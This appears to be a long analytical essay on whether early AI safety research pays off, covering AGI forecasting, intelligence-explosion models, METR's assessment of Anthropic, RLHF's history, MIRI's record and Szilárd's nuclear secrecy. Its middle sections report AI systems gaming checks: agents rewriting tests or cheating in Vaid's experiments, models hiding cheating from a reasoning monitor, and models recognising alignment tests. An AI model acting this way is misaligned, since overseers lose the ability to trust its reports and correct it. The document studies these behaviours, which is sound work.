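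Yudkowsky expected many signs that advanced AI was approaching, but no clear warning. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thinks people make such forecasts mostly because they can't see how to do something, which feels much the same whether success is fifty years away or two. Outsiders are even less likely to see a breakthrough coming, because it depends on what the best-informed team knows, and the average expert knows less.

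These two cases are weak evidence, since Yudkowsky chose them because the experts were wrong, and they don't show how often experts who said "fifty years" were right. He also described a conference where a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named a score of 80% or 90% on a test of common sense on which programs were then scoring 50% to 60%. Within months a program did much better on that test, though it stayed below 80%. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's confidence about the distant future did not come from any model of how the field would progress.

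He thought every sign that AGI was near would be open to argument. When a computer beats a chess champion, for example, people learn something about AI, but they also learn that chess was easier for computers than they had supposed. He therefore predicted that no undeniable sign would come ten, five or even two years before AGI, and that people who put off work until they understood AI better would put it off again the next year.

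One commenter on the essay compared the problem to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the last one, so a forecaster can be badly surprised without having made a mistake. This is a defense of Wright and Fermi, but it doesn't support waiting. It also applies only if AGI depends on a single lucky discovery, the case in which Hanson agrees that early work makes sense.

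Another reader pointed out that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood. Someone could likewise choose a warning sign for AI in advance, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and train people to respond to it. AI companies have since tried something similar by writing thresholds into their safety policies.

Events since ChatGPT have contradicted one part of Yudkowsky's prediction and supported the other. It is now respectable to worry about AI in public, and many leading researchers do. He had said that people might stop being embarrassed to worry very shortly before the end, so anyone who expects AGI next year could say he was right about this too. But attitudes began to change in 2023, which is already more warning than his essay led readers to expect.

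His prediction that people would not agree on how near AGI was has held up well. In 2017 he imagined sceptics objecting, shortly before AGI arrived, that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and specialists still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Most decision-makers may have accepted that AI is dangerous without accepting any sign that they must act by a certain date.

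### Sudden jumps in earlier technologies

A smooth approach would at least give people a trend to watch. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measured how often other technologies had jumped ahead of their trends, and expressed each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose records had been rising by 2 units a year, and the last one, set five years ago, was 600 units. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in 5 years, a jump of 95 years.

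| Technology | Measure | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Energy for a given weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which any material superconducts | 140 years |
| Eli Whitney's cotton gin, 1793 | Cotton cleaned per person per day | 10 to 25 years |
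| AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012 | Errors in labelling images | Under 10 years |
| Chess programs, 1984 to 2018 | Playing strength | None over 10 years |

In 38 trends, the researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years' worth of progress, 39 of them of at least a century's worth. Many of these came from patchy old data. Only 14 of the 39 were clear breaks from a well-established trend. Ten events produced those 14 jumps, and about a third of the trends had at least one.

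AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to have jumped, so a third is roughly an upper limit for similar technologies. Even in this sample, clear large jumps accounted on average for only 14% of progress. This supports Hanson, who drew the same conclusion from academic citations and the gradual improvement of locomotives.

Progress in training AI also seems to come mostly in small steps. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, with an average saving of only about 4% per step.

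But a jump too small for the study to record could still use up much of the warning time. *Over eight months of progress in two* analyses Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview this year, when the company's models made more than eight months of progress in two months. By the study's method, this is a jump of about half a year, a twentieth the size of the smallest jump it recorded. If AGI is two years away, half a year is a quarter of the time left.

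A trend can also become steeper without jumping. Airspeed records rose by 16 miles per hour a year until 1956 and by 129 a year afterwards. A steeper trend may leave less time than a single jump would, because the faster pace continues.

### How a software intelligence explosion would work

The main reason to expect such a change in AI is that AI systems may take over the research that improves them. Forethought published models of this process in 2025. If AI did all the research on AI software while the number of computer chips stayed fixed, better software would let the same chips run more or cleverer AI researchers, which would then improve the software further.

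New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling that total makes the software four times as good.

The reason that 1 is the dividing line takes three steps:

1. To double the quality of the software, the total research ever done must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
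2. Once it has doubled, the AI workforce does research twice as fast.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2 times as long as the one before. This is less than 1 if *r* is above 1, so the doublings come faster and faster.

Forethought's researchers thought *r* was probably between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central guess of about 1.2. The table shows how much this range matters, assuming that the first doubling takes six months and nothing else slows progress. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as good.

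| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times | 9,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 times | 12 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3.1 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 15 months |

At 1.2, the last five doublings take more than a year, so people might still notice and react. At 3.6, they take about five weeks. Real software must also approach some limit, which Forethought's models include but the table does not. Working from uncertain inputs, Forethought judged that there was about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

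The main objection is that chips for experiments are scarce, so much of a larger AI workforce would be left waiting for them. Economists model this with a formula in which the speed of research is (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ). Here *L* is research labour and *K* is computing power, both starting at 1 and equally important, and a more negative ρ means that labour is a poorer substitute for computing power. If *K* stays at 1, even unlimited labour can't raise the speed above 2^(−1/ρ). That limit is 2 times the starting speed if ρ is −1, 4 times if it is −0.5 and 32 times if it is −0.2.

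Nobody has a reliable estimate of ρ for AI research. Those who expect an explosion reply that clever researchers waste fewer experiments and can learn a lot from small ones, which need less compute as software improves. Critics answer that some discoveries work only at the largest scale, so testing them still takes a lot of compute. On this view, progress would speed up for a while and then settle at a new pace.

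### Evidence that AI research is speeding up

The closest look at this process inside a company is METR's November assessment of Anthropic. METR had access to internal data for about 11 weeks and conducted about 15 staff interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main results ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself). Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on a combined benchmark index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of a rough doubling covered only well-specified tasks, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

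METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the current speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though it considered this figure very uncertain. This makes the tightest version of the computing objection harder to believe, since a ceiling of two would leave almost no room for further gains, even though people still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

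Infobae also cautions that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader redrew METR's chart and found that the data fitted quite well with a single jump at the Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. If so, part of the doubling was a one-time jump.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted so much of the roughly 100-page report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. So the best evidence for a warning may also be the most dangerous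 to publish.

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for a dramatic acceleration in progress. Based on METR's report, Ajeya Cotra thought the company had already met it. Five days after the report came out, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its general rate of progress and on models it expected to build, and said that current models had not yet shown the effect. This is the closest thing so far to an alarm chosen in advance, but Anthropic itself wrote the threshold, held the evidence and judged whether it had met the threshold.

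If progress keeps accelerating, any warning will also be shorter than it looks. Suppose people accept a warning sign when four years of progress at the old rate remain before it is too late to prepare. At twice the old rate, they have two years. If the rate is already double and doubles again each year, they have about 15 months.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave different evidence, the pretraining loss of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, before any further training for particular uses. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical (geometric mean) probability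 that the models gave to the correct next piece rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss over time. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, that would take about three to four years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one.

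Pachocki credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power. Unlike METR in its account of Anthropic, he gives AI only a small part, though he says it contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. A commenter in *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the steep slope is unlikely to last. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Toby Ord worries that the slope's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

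Loss also doesn't reflect some of the most important progress. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. Someone who watched only the loss from 2023 to late 2025 would have seen little change while AI learned to reason through long problems.

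### Why surveys of the speed-up are unreliable

AI companies also ask their staff how much faster AI makes them. In informal polls at Anthropic, users of its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR called these polls very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and finishing some of their tasks faster does not make the whole company advance 12 times as fast.

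People may also be wrong about their own speed. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI allowed or forbidden at random on each one. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reports that the programmers believed AI had saved them 20% of their time, when it had made them 19% slower. AI has improved a lot since then, so the trial doesn't measure how much it helps today, but it does show that programmers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

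Survey questions about productivity can be ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes an earlier claim of fourfold productivity strictly, to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all its AI help if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay considers it very unlikely that the claim is true in this sense. In May, METR (2026) criticised another Anthropic survey for its small sample and for the coarseness and framing of its questions.

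Counting code avoids relying on opinion, but it can overstate progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, inferred that AI had at least doubled the productivity of individual researchers. A commenter objected that easier coding lets people test many more ideas without finding good ones any more often. In that case, the amount of code could rise much more than useful progress.

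In a more direct test, METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve the training method used in the NanoGPT speedrun, which people had already refined. The Decoder reports that the best two models gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain, mostly on ideas that fail. These models used a large research budget much less effectively than people do, though newer ones may do better. The result fits METR's finding that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people.

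### How people could miss the signs

Even gradual progress can give little warning, partly because a test can't show how much better the next model is once current models solve nearly every task in it. A reader quoted in *wunan's Shortform* noticed that an Anthropic report described all the company's tests of AI research ability as close to this point. The company had to rely partly on staff opinion, and the report included a survey in which the median user reported a twofold speed-up.

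Tests can also cause false alarms. METR's *Notes* describes a March study of AI-written code that passed a well-known programming test, about half of which the software's maintainers would have rejected. After several false alarms, officials might reasonably discount a high score that did signal danger.

Outsiders would also get less warning because companies use their best models before anyone outside sees them. METR's assessment covered three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace of progress. The unreleased models made that explanation much harder to defend, and outsiders learned this only because Anthropic had invited METR in. This fits Yudkowsky's point about Fermi that the people with the best evidence work on the leading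 project, while everyone else judges from older results.

A delay of a few months would matter little over decades of AI progress but a great deal in a software intelligence explosion that lasted less than a year. Such an explosion could begin with models that no customer has used, in which case rules that require tests only before public release would come too late. METR pointed out this weakness in January 2025, according to its *Updates*.

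Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In a METR study from November, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used AI agents to investigate 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability. They found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that can recognise an alignment test could behave well only during the test, and Bostrom's treacherous turn requires this ability. The study doesn't show that the models misbehave when nobody is testing them.

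Pachocki expects models to get even better at noticing tests as their loss falls, and expects today's main methods of checking alignment to become less reliable. He also says he doesn't know which new abilities will appear next and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Researchers could therefore correctly predict when the loss will reach 0.70 and still have no warning of what the model could do.

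## Whether early safety work has helped

Some researchers began work on AI safety without waiting for a warning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) started working on the alignment problem around 2003, nearly two decades before ChatGPT, and other groups followed. Enough time has passed to compare their predictions and methods with the AI systems built since.

### Three predictions from 2015

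Alexander argued that useful research was already possible and gave three examples of problems to study: an AI might tamper with its own reward, make decisions by a faulty rule, or follow instructions too literally.

He called the first problem wireheading, after patients with electrodes in the reward centres of their brains who pressed a button to stimulate them thousands of times an hour. He thought nearly any system that learns from rewards would have this weakness, but that only a very intelligent one could exploit it, and even a human-level AI might not manage to.

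AI systems showed a milder version of this much sooner, called *reward hacking*, in which they earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in how people measure the work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that earns its reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. Coding agents have gone further and come close to what Alexander described, by rewriting the tests that check their code or exploiting the program that grades it.

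Training on rewards seems to encourage models to exploit loopholes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 did so 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained further on rewards, did so 13.9% of the time. According to the survey, results from one family of models shouldn't be used to infer a general rate, but the difference is in the direction Alexander predicted.

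*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether agents learn to cheat from one another. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. They were instructed not to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the test.

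| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before seeing anyone's work | 33% |
| In a team, after seeing only honest work | 4% |
| After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The 33% was mostly due to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

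These figures show that a model can look honest when tested alone and behave very differently in a team. They don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task had a faulty test.

Engineers have had years of warning about reward hacking. Dario Amodei and colleagues described it in a 2016 paper on concrete problems in AI safety, and Victoria Krakovna and colleagues published a catalogue of dozens of real cases in 2020. In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues formally defined a reward as hackable if pursuing it can worsen the result people want. Researchers still use a set of test environments from 2017. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) applied them to language models, and in one environment all four models tested scored close to the estimated maximum.

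Early researchers supplied a vocabulary, examples and tests, but ten years after their warning there was still no reliable remedy. An obvious remedy can even make the problem worse. Vaid describes an earlier study in which researchers penalised models whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it.

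Alexander's second prediction has fared less well. He feared that an AI deciding by formal mathematics could fall for Pascal's Wager. By that reasoning, it should prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of a reward worth a trillion to a certain 100, because the gamble is worth 1,000 on average. Today's language models don't usually decide by multiplying probabilities and rewards. They learn from human writing and pick up many human habits of judgement, so nobody had to solve Pascal's Wager to build a useful chatbot. The agents in Vaid's experiments were easy to lead astray, but through a teammate's example rather than an extravagant promise. The problem could still return if developers build systems that plan by explicit calculation.

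The third prediction was half right. Alexander's example was an AI that is asked to end world hunger and does so by killing everyone who is starving. Language models usually understand what people mean by such a request, so the simplest form of the problem has largely gone away. But he also said that an AI might understand its instructions and still not follow them unless its makers gave it the desire to, and many of Vaid's agents broke a clear rule they had been given.

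### Yudkowsky on neural networks

Yudkowsky was right in 2006 that people would not know how neural networks reach their decisions. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside these networks, has become the largest branch of safety research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts 2,328 safety papers at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019, of which 657 are about interpretability.

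Yudkowsky deserves only modest credit for this prediction, because many people already complained that neural networks were black boxes. He also doubted for years that they would lead to powerful AI. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a critic quotes a review by Clara Collier, who says that he later admitted this was a mistake but that MIRI's argument hardly changed when the technology did. A MIRI employee replies that the choice of technology never mattered to the argument, since any sufficiently powerful system would be hard to align. If so, neural networks don't refute Yudkowsky, but an argument that applies to every design was little help to researchers deciding which designs to study.

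Yudkowsky gave more specific views in 2013, in a discussion with the funder Holden Karnofsky and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript. Amodei doubted that an AI would necessarily be dangerous just because nobody understood its visual system. Yudkowsky largely agreed about vision, but he was more worried about opaque methods that choose actions, most of all when a system uses them to change itself. Companies now use neural networks for all of these purposes, including writing code for the next generation of models, so people now have to deal with the case that worried him most.

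### From human preferences to ChatGPT

The clearest success of early safety research is a method for training AI on goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published it in June 2017. They used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip:

1. The robot tries out movements, at first more or less at random.
2. A person watches two short clips and chooses the one that looks more like a backflip.
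3. A second network, the reward model, gives each clip a score and learns to predict the person's choices. If the scores are *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). A lead of one point means a 73% chance.
4. The robot practises to raise its predicted score, and the person keeps comparing new clips.

The robot learned from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. But the method rewards whatever looks good to the person judging. The researchers noticed that a robot hand meant to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

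| Date | What researchers used the method for | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Simulated robots and video games | |
| September 2019 | Text written by GPT-2 | 27 |
| September 2020 | Summaries of online posts | 12 |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions | 16 |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | 10 |

The lead time from the first paper to ChatGPT was therefore 65 months. Not all of that time was needed for the work, because for the first 20 months, until GPT-2 came out in February 2019, researchers had no comparably fluent language model to train. The 35 months from GPT-2 to InstructGPT are a better guide to how long the steps that had to be done in sequence took, because each project built on the one before. Even this figure may be too high, since researchers also had to wait for GPT-3, which appeared in mid-2020.

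If this work had started only when GPT-3 came out and had taken the same 35 months, something like InstructGPT would have arrived around May 2023, 16 months later than it did. More money might have shortened the delay. Computer scientists had also been training programs on human feedback since at least 2008, for reasons unrelated to AI risk, so someone else might have developed the method at about the same time.

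Three years is still a long lead time when forecasters see a serious chance that AI research will be fully automated within two. This was also a favourable case, because the idea was simple and researchers could test it on real systems at every step.

### MIRI's mathematics

From 2013, MIRI took a more ambitious approach, concentrating on *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner should think, act and reason about itself.

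One of the problems concerns an AI that designs its own successor. A careful AI might require proof that the successor's conclusions will be true before switching it on. But by Löb's theorem (1955), a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, it is true" only if it can already prove the statement. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. So an AI can't use proof to establish full trust in a successor that reasons by the same rules. A commenter in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023) called the focus on this obstacle "self-defeating perfectionism", since people already verify complicated, safety-critical software without settling such questions.

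In the 2013 discussion, Steinhardt objected that MIRI was too sure developers would have to build safety in from the beginning. He thought that the more technical work researchers did on safety, the later in the design developers could add it. Yudkowsky had little hope that giving finished results to a careless AGI project 30 years later would make its system safe.

So far developers have done what Steinhardt suggested, training a language model first on text and then on human preferences. Yudkowsky may still be right that safety added so late will not hold up in a superintelligence.

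In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to new research, much of it unpublished, which aimed to find a basis for AI other than today's machine learning. Its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that this project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind it. MIRI gave up partly because the work was too slow for the time he thought was left.

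Soares was writing only about the newer project, though some people apply this verdict to everything MIRI did. The agent foundations team continued until June 2024, when it left to work independently. MIRI explained that Yudkowsky and Soares had become increasingly pessimistic about significant results arriving in time. In January of that year, MIRI (2024) had already said that nobody, itself included, had made much progress compared with what was needed, and that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research.

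The employee who defended MIRI in the fundraiser comments has a more favorable view of the mathematical work. This person considers the agent foundations team a clear success at the time and thinks many of its ideas have become basic to discussions of how AI agents work. They think the later project was the right bet but came to essentially nothing. The conference count includes 27 papers on agent foundations, 1.2% of the safety total, which suggests that the work has had limited influence on mainstream research, although much of it appears elsewhere.

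After 11 years, the mathematical programme had not produced a method that developers use in their main systems. The contrast with human feedback suggests that early research becomes useful sooner when people can test it on existing systems. But two cases are weak evidence, and human feedback is famous only because it succeeded. The mathematics may also take longer to become useful. A commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 newsletter* (2024) wanted the programme to continue so that its results would be ready if AI systems take over much of alignment research.

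### How large the field has become

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives the most recent count of safety papers. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at the three conferences as about safety or not, based on their titles and abstracts.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
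| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two conferences only) | 999 | 8.3% |

About 91% of the safety papers came out in 2024 or later, so people who expected most of the work to happen late have been right so far about its quantity. But in 2019 the field was almost empty, and each paper could have a large influence.

The trend depends heavily on what counts as safety. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a similar definition for ten conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. *Brainrot* (2026) used a broader definition and found a share of about 9% in 2022 and 12% in 2025. Under the broader definition, the field was never that small, and its share grew by only a third in three years.

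The number of people working on AI safety is less encouraging. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety that year, 600 of them on technical research. The estimate for 2022 was 400 in total. A reader pointed out that later revisions had always raised the older figures, and suggested that the true number might be one and a half to two times as high.

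The technical safety workforce had grown by about 21% a year. Another reader thought the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If those figures are right, the number of safety researchers per capability researcher falls by about 10% a year, taking 35% as the growth rate for capability researchers. Safety can still gain a larger share of conference papers, because people outside the organisations in the headcount write many of them.

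Mint's March 2026 column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the research firm Glass.ai searched public profiles and found 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3% of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000. The first three companies called the figure too low but wouldn't give their own, and Anthropic said that safety is part of the work of all its key teams.

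### People as the main return

Ord predicted in 2014 that early effort would do more good by enlarging the field than by solving specific problems. The careers of the people in the 2013 discussion support him. Amodei and Steinhardt both helped write the 2016 paper on concrete problems. So did Christiano, who in 2013 was developing a theory of probability and logic that had come out of a MIRI workshop. Christiano then led the 2017 work on human preferences, the method behind ChatGPT. That method did not come from MIRI's mathematics, but the mathematics had attracted Christiano. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

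Institutions also needed an early start. The research centre GovAI began about ten years ago, on a premise that its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes as speculative at the time. By 2025 it had an estimated 40 staff working on AI governance. A government that wanted advice after ChatGPT's release could ask people who had spent years on the subject.

The conference papers provide weaker support. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text did. Most of the growth has come from outsiders, and much of it followed the release of ChatGPT, which suggests that many researchers would have turned to safety anyway once they had powerful systems to study. But the newcomers could use problems, tests and terms that the earlier group had developed.

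### Whether early concern sped AI up

The most serious charge against early safety work is that it helped create the danger. MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would lead to better morals. They gave up this assumption within about three years, but their writing and events continued to get people interested in building AGI.

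In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. According to Altman, Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind find funding when few investors took AGI seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. The remark may have been partly a taunt, but other evidence points the same way:

- The investor Peter Thiel funded both MIRI and DeepMind in their early years.
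- Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared what Google would do with DeepMind.
- Open Philanthropy, a major funder of safety research, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.
- Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021 as a company more focused on safety.

Each new AI company was supposed to be safer than the last but added another competitor to the race. Training on human preferences also intensified the race. It made language models more obedient and therefore much easier to sell, and the success of ChatGPT drew a lot of money into AI.

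Defenders can answer that AI didn't depend on any of these people. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation. Faster chips came largely from the market for video games. Large companies in the United States and China had commercial reasons to build capable AI whether or not anyone worried about superintelligence. On this view, early concern might have brought the present systems forward by a few years and made some of their developers more careful.

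The companies have also done some of the safety research. Google DeepMind's staff appear on 107 of the 2,328 conference papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. That is a real contribution, but it is at most a tenth of the total, so it doesn't show that the extra competition was worth it.

Silva objects instead that AI safety has drawn attention away from people whom AI already harms. Only 11% of the safety papers in Silva's count mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. These figures show how narrow the field's interests are, but not what its researchers would have studied otherwise, and many might have worked on making AI more capable.

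### Unprepared for public attention

Some critics think the early researchers prepared for the wrong thing. In 2023 a long-time reader of the forum LessWrong asked why, after 20 years of warnings, nobody had media training, policy proposals or simple explanations ready when the public took an interest. Twenty years would have been long enough to train a generation of people for jobs in government.

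Forum members replied that their community had been tiny until 2022 and that few of its computer scientists had any talent for publicity. They also said that nobody knew which policies to ask for, so any plan would have gone out of date within a couple of years. A safety researcher at an AI company had expected the subject to become mainstream gradually, with proposals growing bolder as more people were convinced. If the researcher had foreseen how suddenly it would happen, the community could have prepared some very bold proposals in advance.

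MIRI's expectations also turned out to be wrong. It had more hope for a technical solution than for an international agreement until technical progress disappointed it, and in 2023 it was surprised by how seriously US senators took the risk of human extinction.

Others rejected the criticism. One commenter said the 20 years of groundwork had made the danger a respectable concern and persuaded the British government to spend millions on safety. A researcher at the Center for AI Safety had seen the change coming in 2022 and switched from technical work to public explanation. The researcher held back one finished paper for months so that it would appear after GPT-4, and thought another had come out about a year too early. A year's foresight was therefore enough for publicity, but the people who could advise governments had needed much longer to learn their subject.

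### The missing comparison

It is hard to tell whether early concern helped, because nobody can observe how the years since 2000 would have gone without MIRI, the 2016 paper or the founding of OpenAI. The answer depends on when other people would have built similar systems, how careful they would have been, and how soon ordinary researchers would have taken up safety on their own.

Suppose early concern saved researchers two years of work on a countermeasure. If it also brought AGI forward by three years, they would be a year worse off, but if it brought AGI forward by only one year, they would be a year better off. The evidence fits both guesses, so it doesn't settle whether early concern helped.

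The event the early researchers were preparing for also hasn't happened yet. Training on human preferences looks like their best result because it works on present systems, but it could fail on an AI that is good at deceiving the people who judge it. MIRI's mathematics, which looks like a poor investment today, might then matter more.

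## How people met earlier dangers they had been warned of

People who favour waiting often point out that humanity has coped with other dangers once they came close. *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* argues that forecasters too often expect people to sleepwalk into disaster because they overlook how hard people work to avoid it. Marx, for example, predicted that the ruling classes would do nothing to prevent a revolution. Several foreseen dangers have since arrived or passed, so we can check when people acted and whether earlier work helped.

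### Szilárd and the atomic bomb

The physicist Leó Szilárd, who had fled the Nazis, began to wonder in London in 1933 whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. If a neutron struck a nucleus and made it emit two more, these could strike other nuclei, and the process would release enormous energy. He patented the idea in 1934, four years before anyone discovered nuclear fission. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), the patent described how such a reaction might explode. The British War Office refused to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936.

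Katja Grace studied whether Szilárd's early action had reduced the danger, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions. It is unclear whether he meant the patent to hide the idea or to interest the military, but it did neither.

In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart (1976) describes how Szilárd also proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Szilárd expected many people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Britain's leading physicists considered his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. They also disliked secrecy and suspected he wanted the patent for the money.

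In January 1939 Szilárd, by then in New York, learned that uranium nuclei could split. A bomb now seemed possible if each split released enough neutrons. He asked Enrico Fermi to keep research on the question secret, and Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

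After Germany invaded the rest of Czechoslovakia in March, Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication. Within weeks Szilárd and his friends had also won over a rival group in Washington, prominent British physicists and the editor of the main American physics journal. They still needed Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris to agree. Joliot believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. He also feared that others would publish first, and he could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to an agreement promoted by two refugees. He refused, and in April his group published an estimate of the number of neutrons. Official research programmes followed in Britain and Germany.

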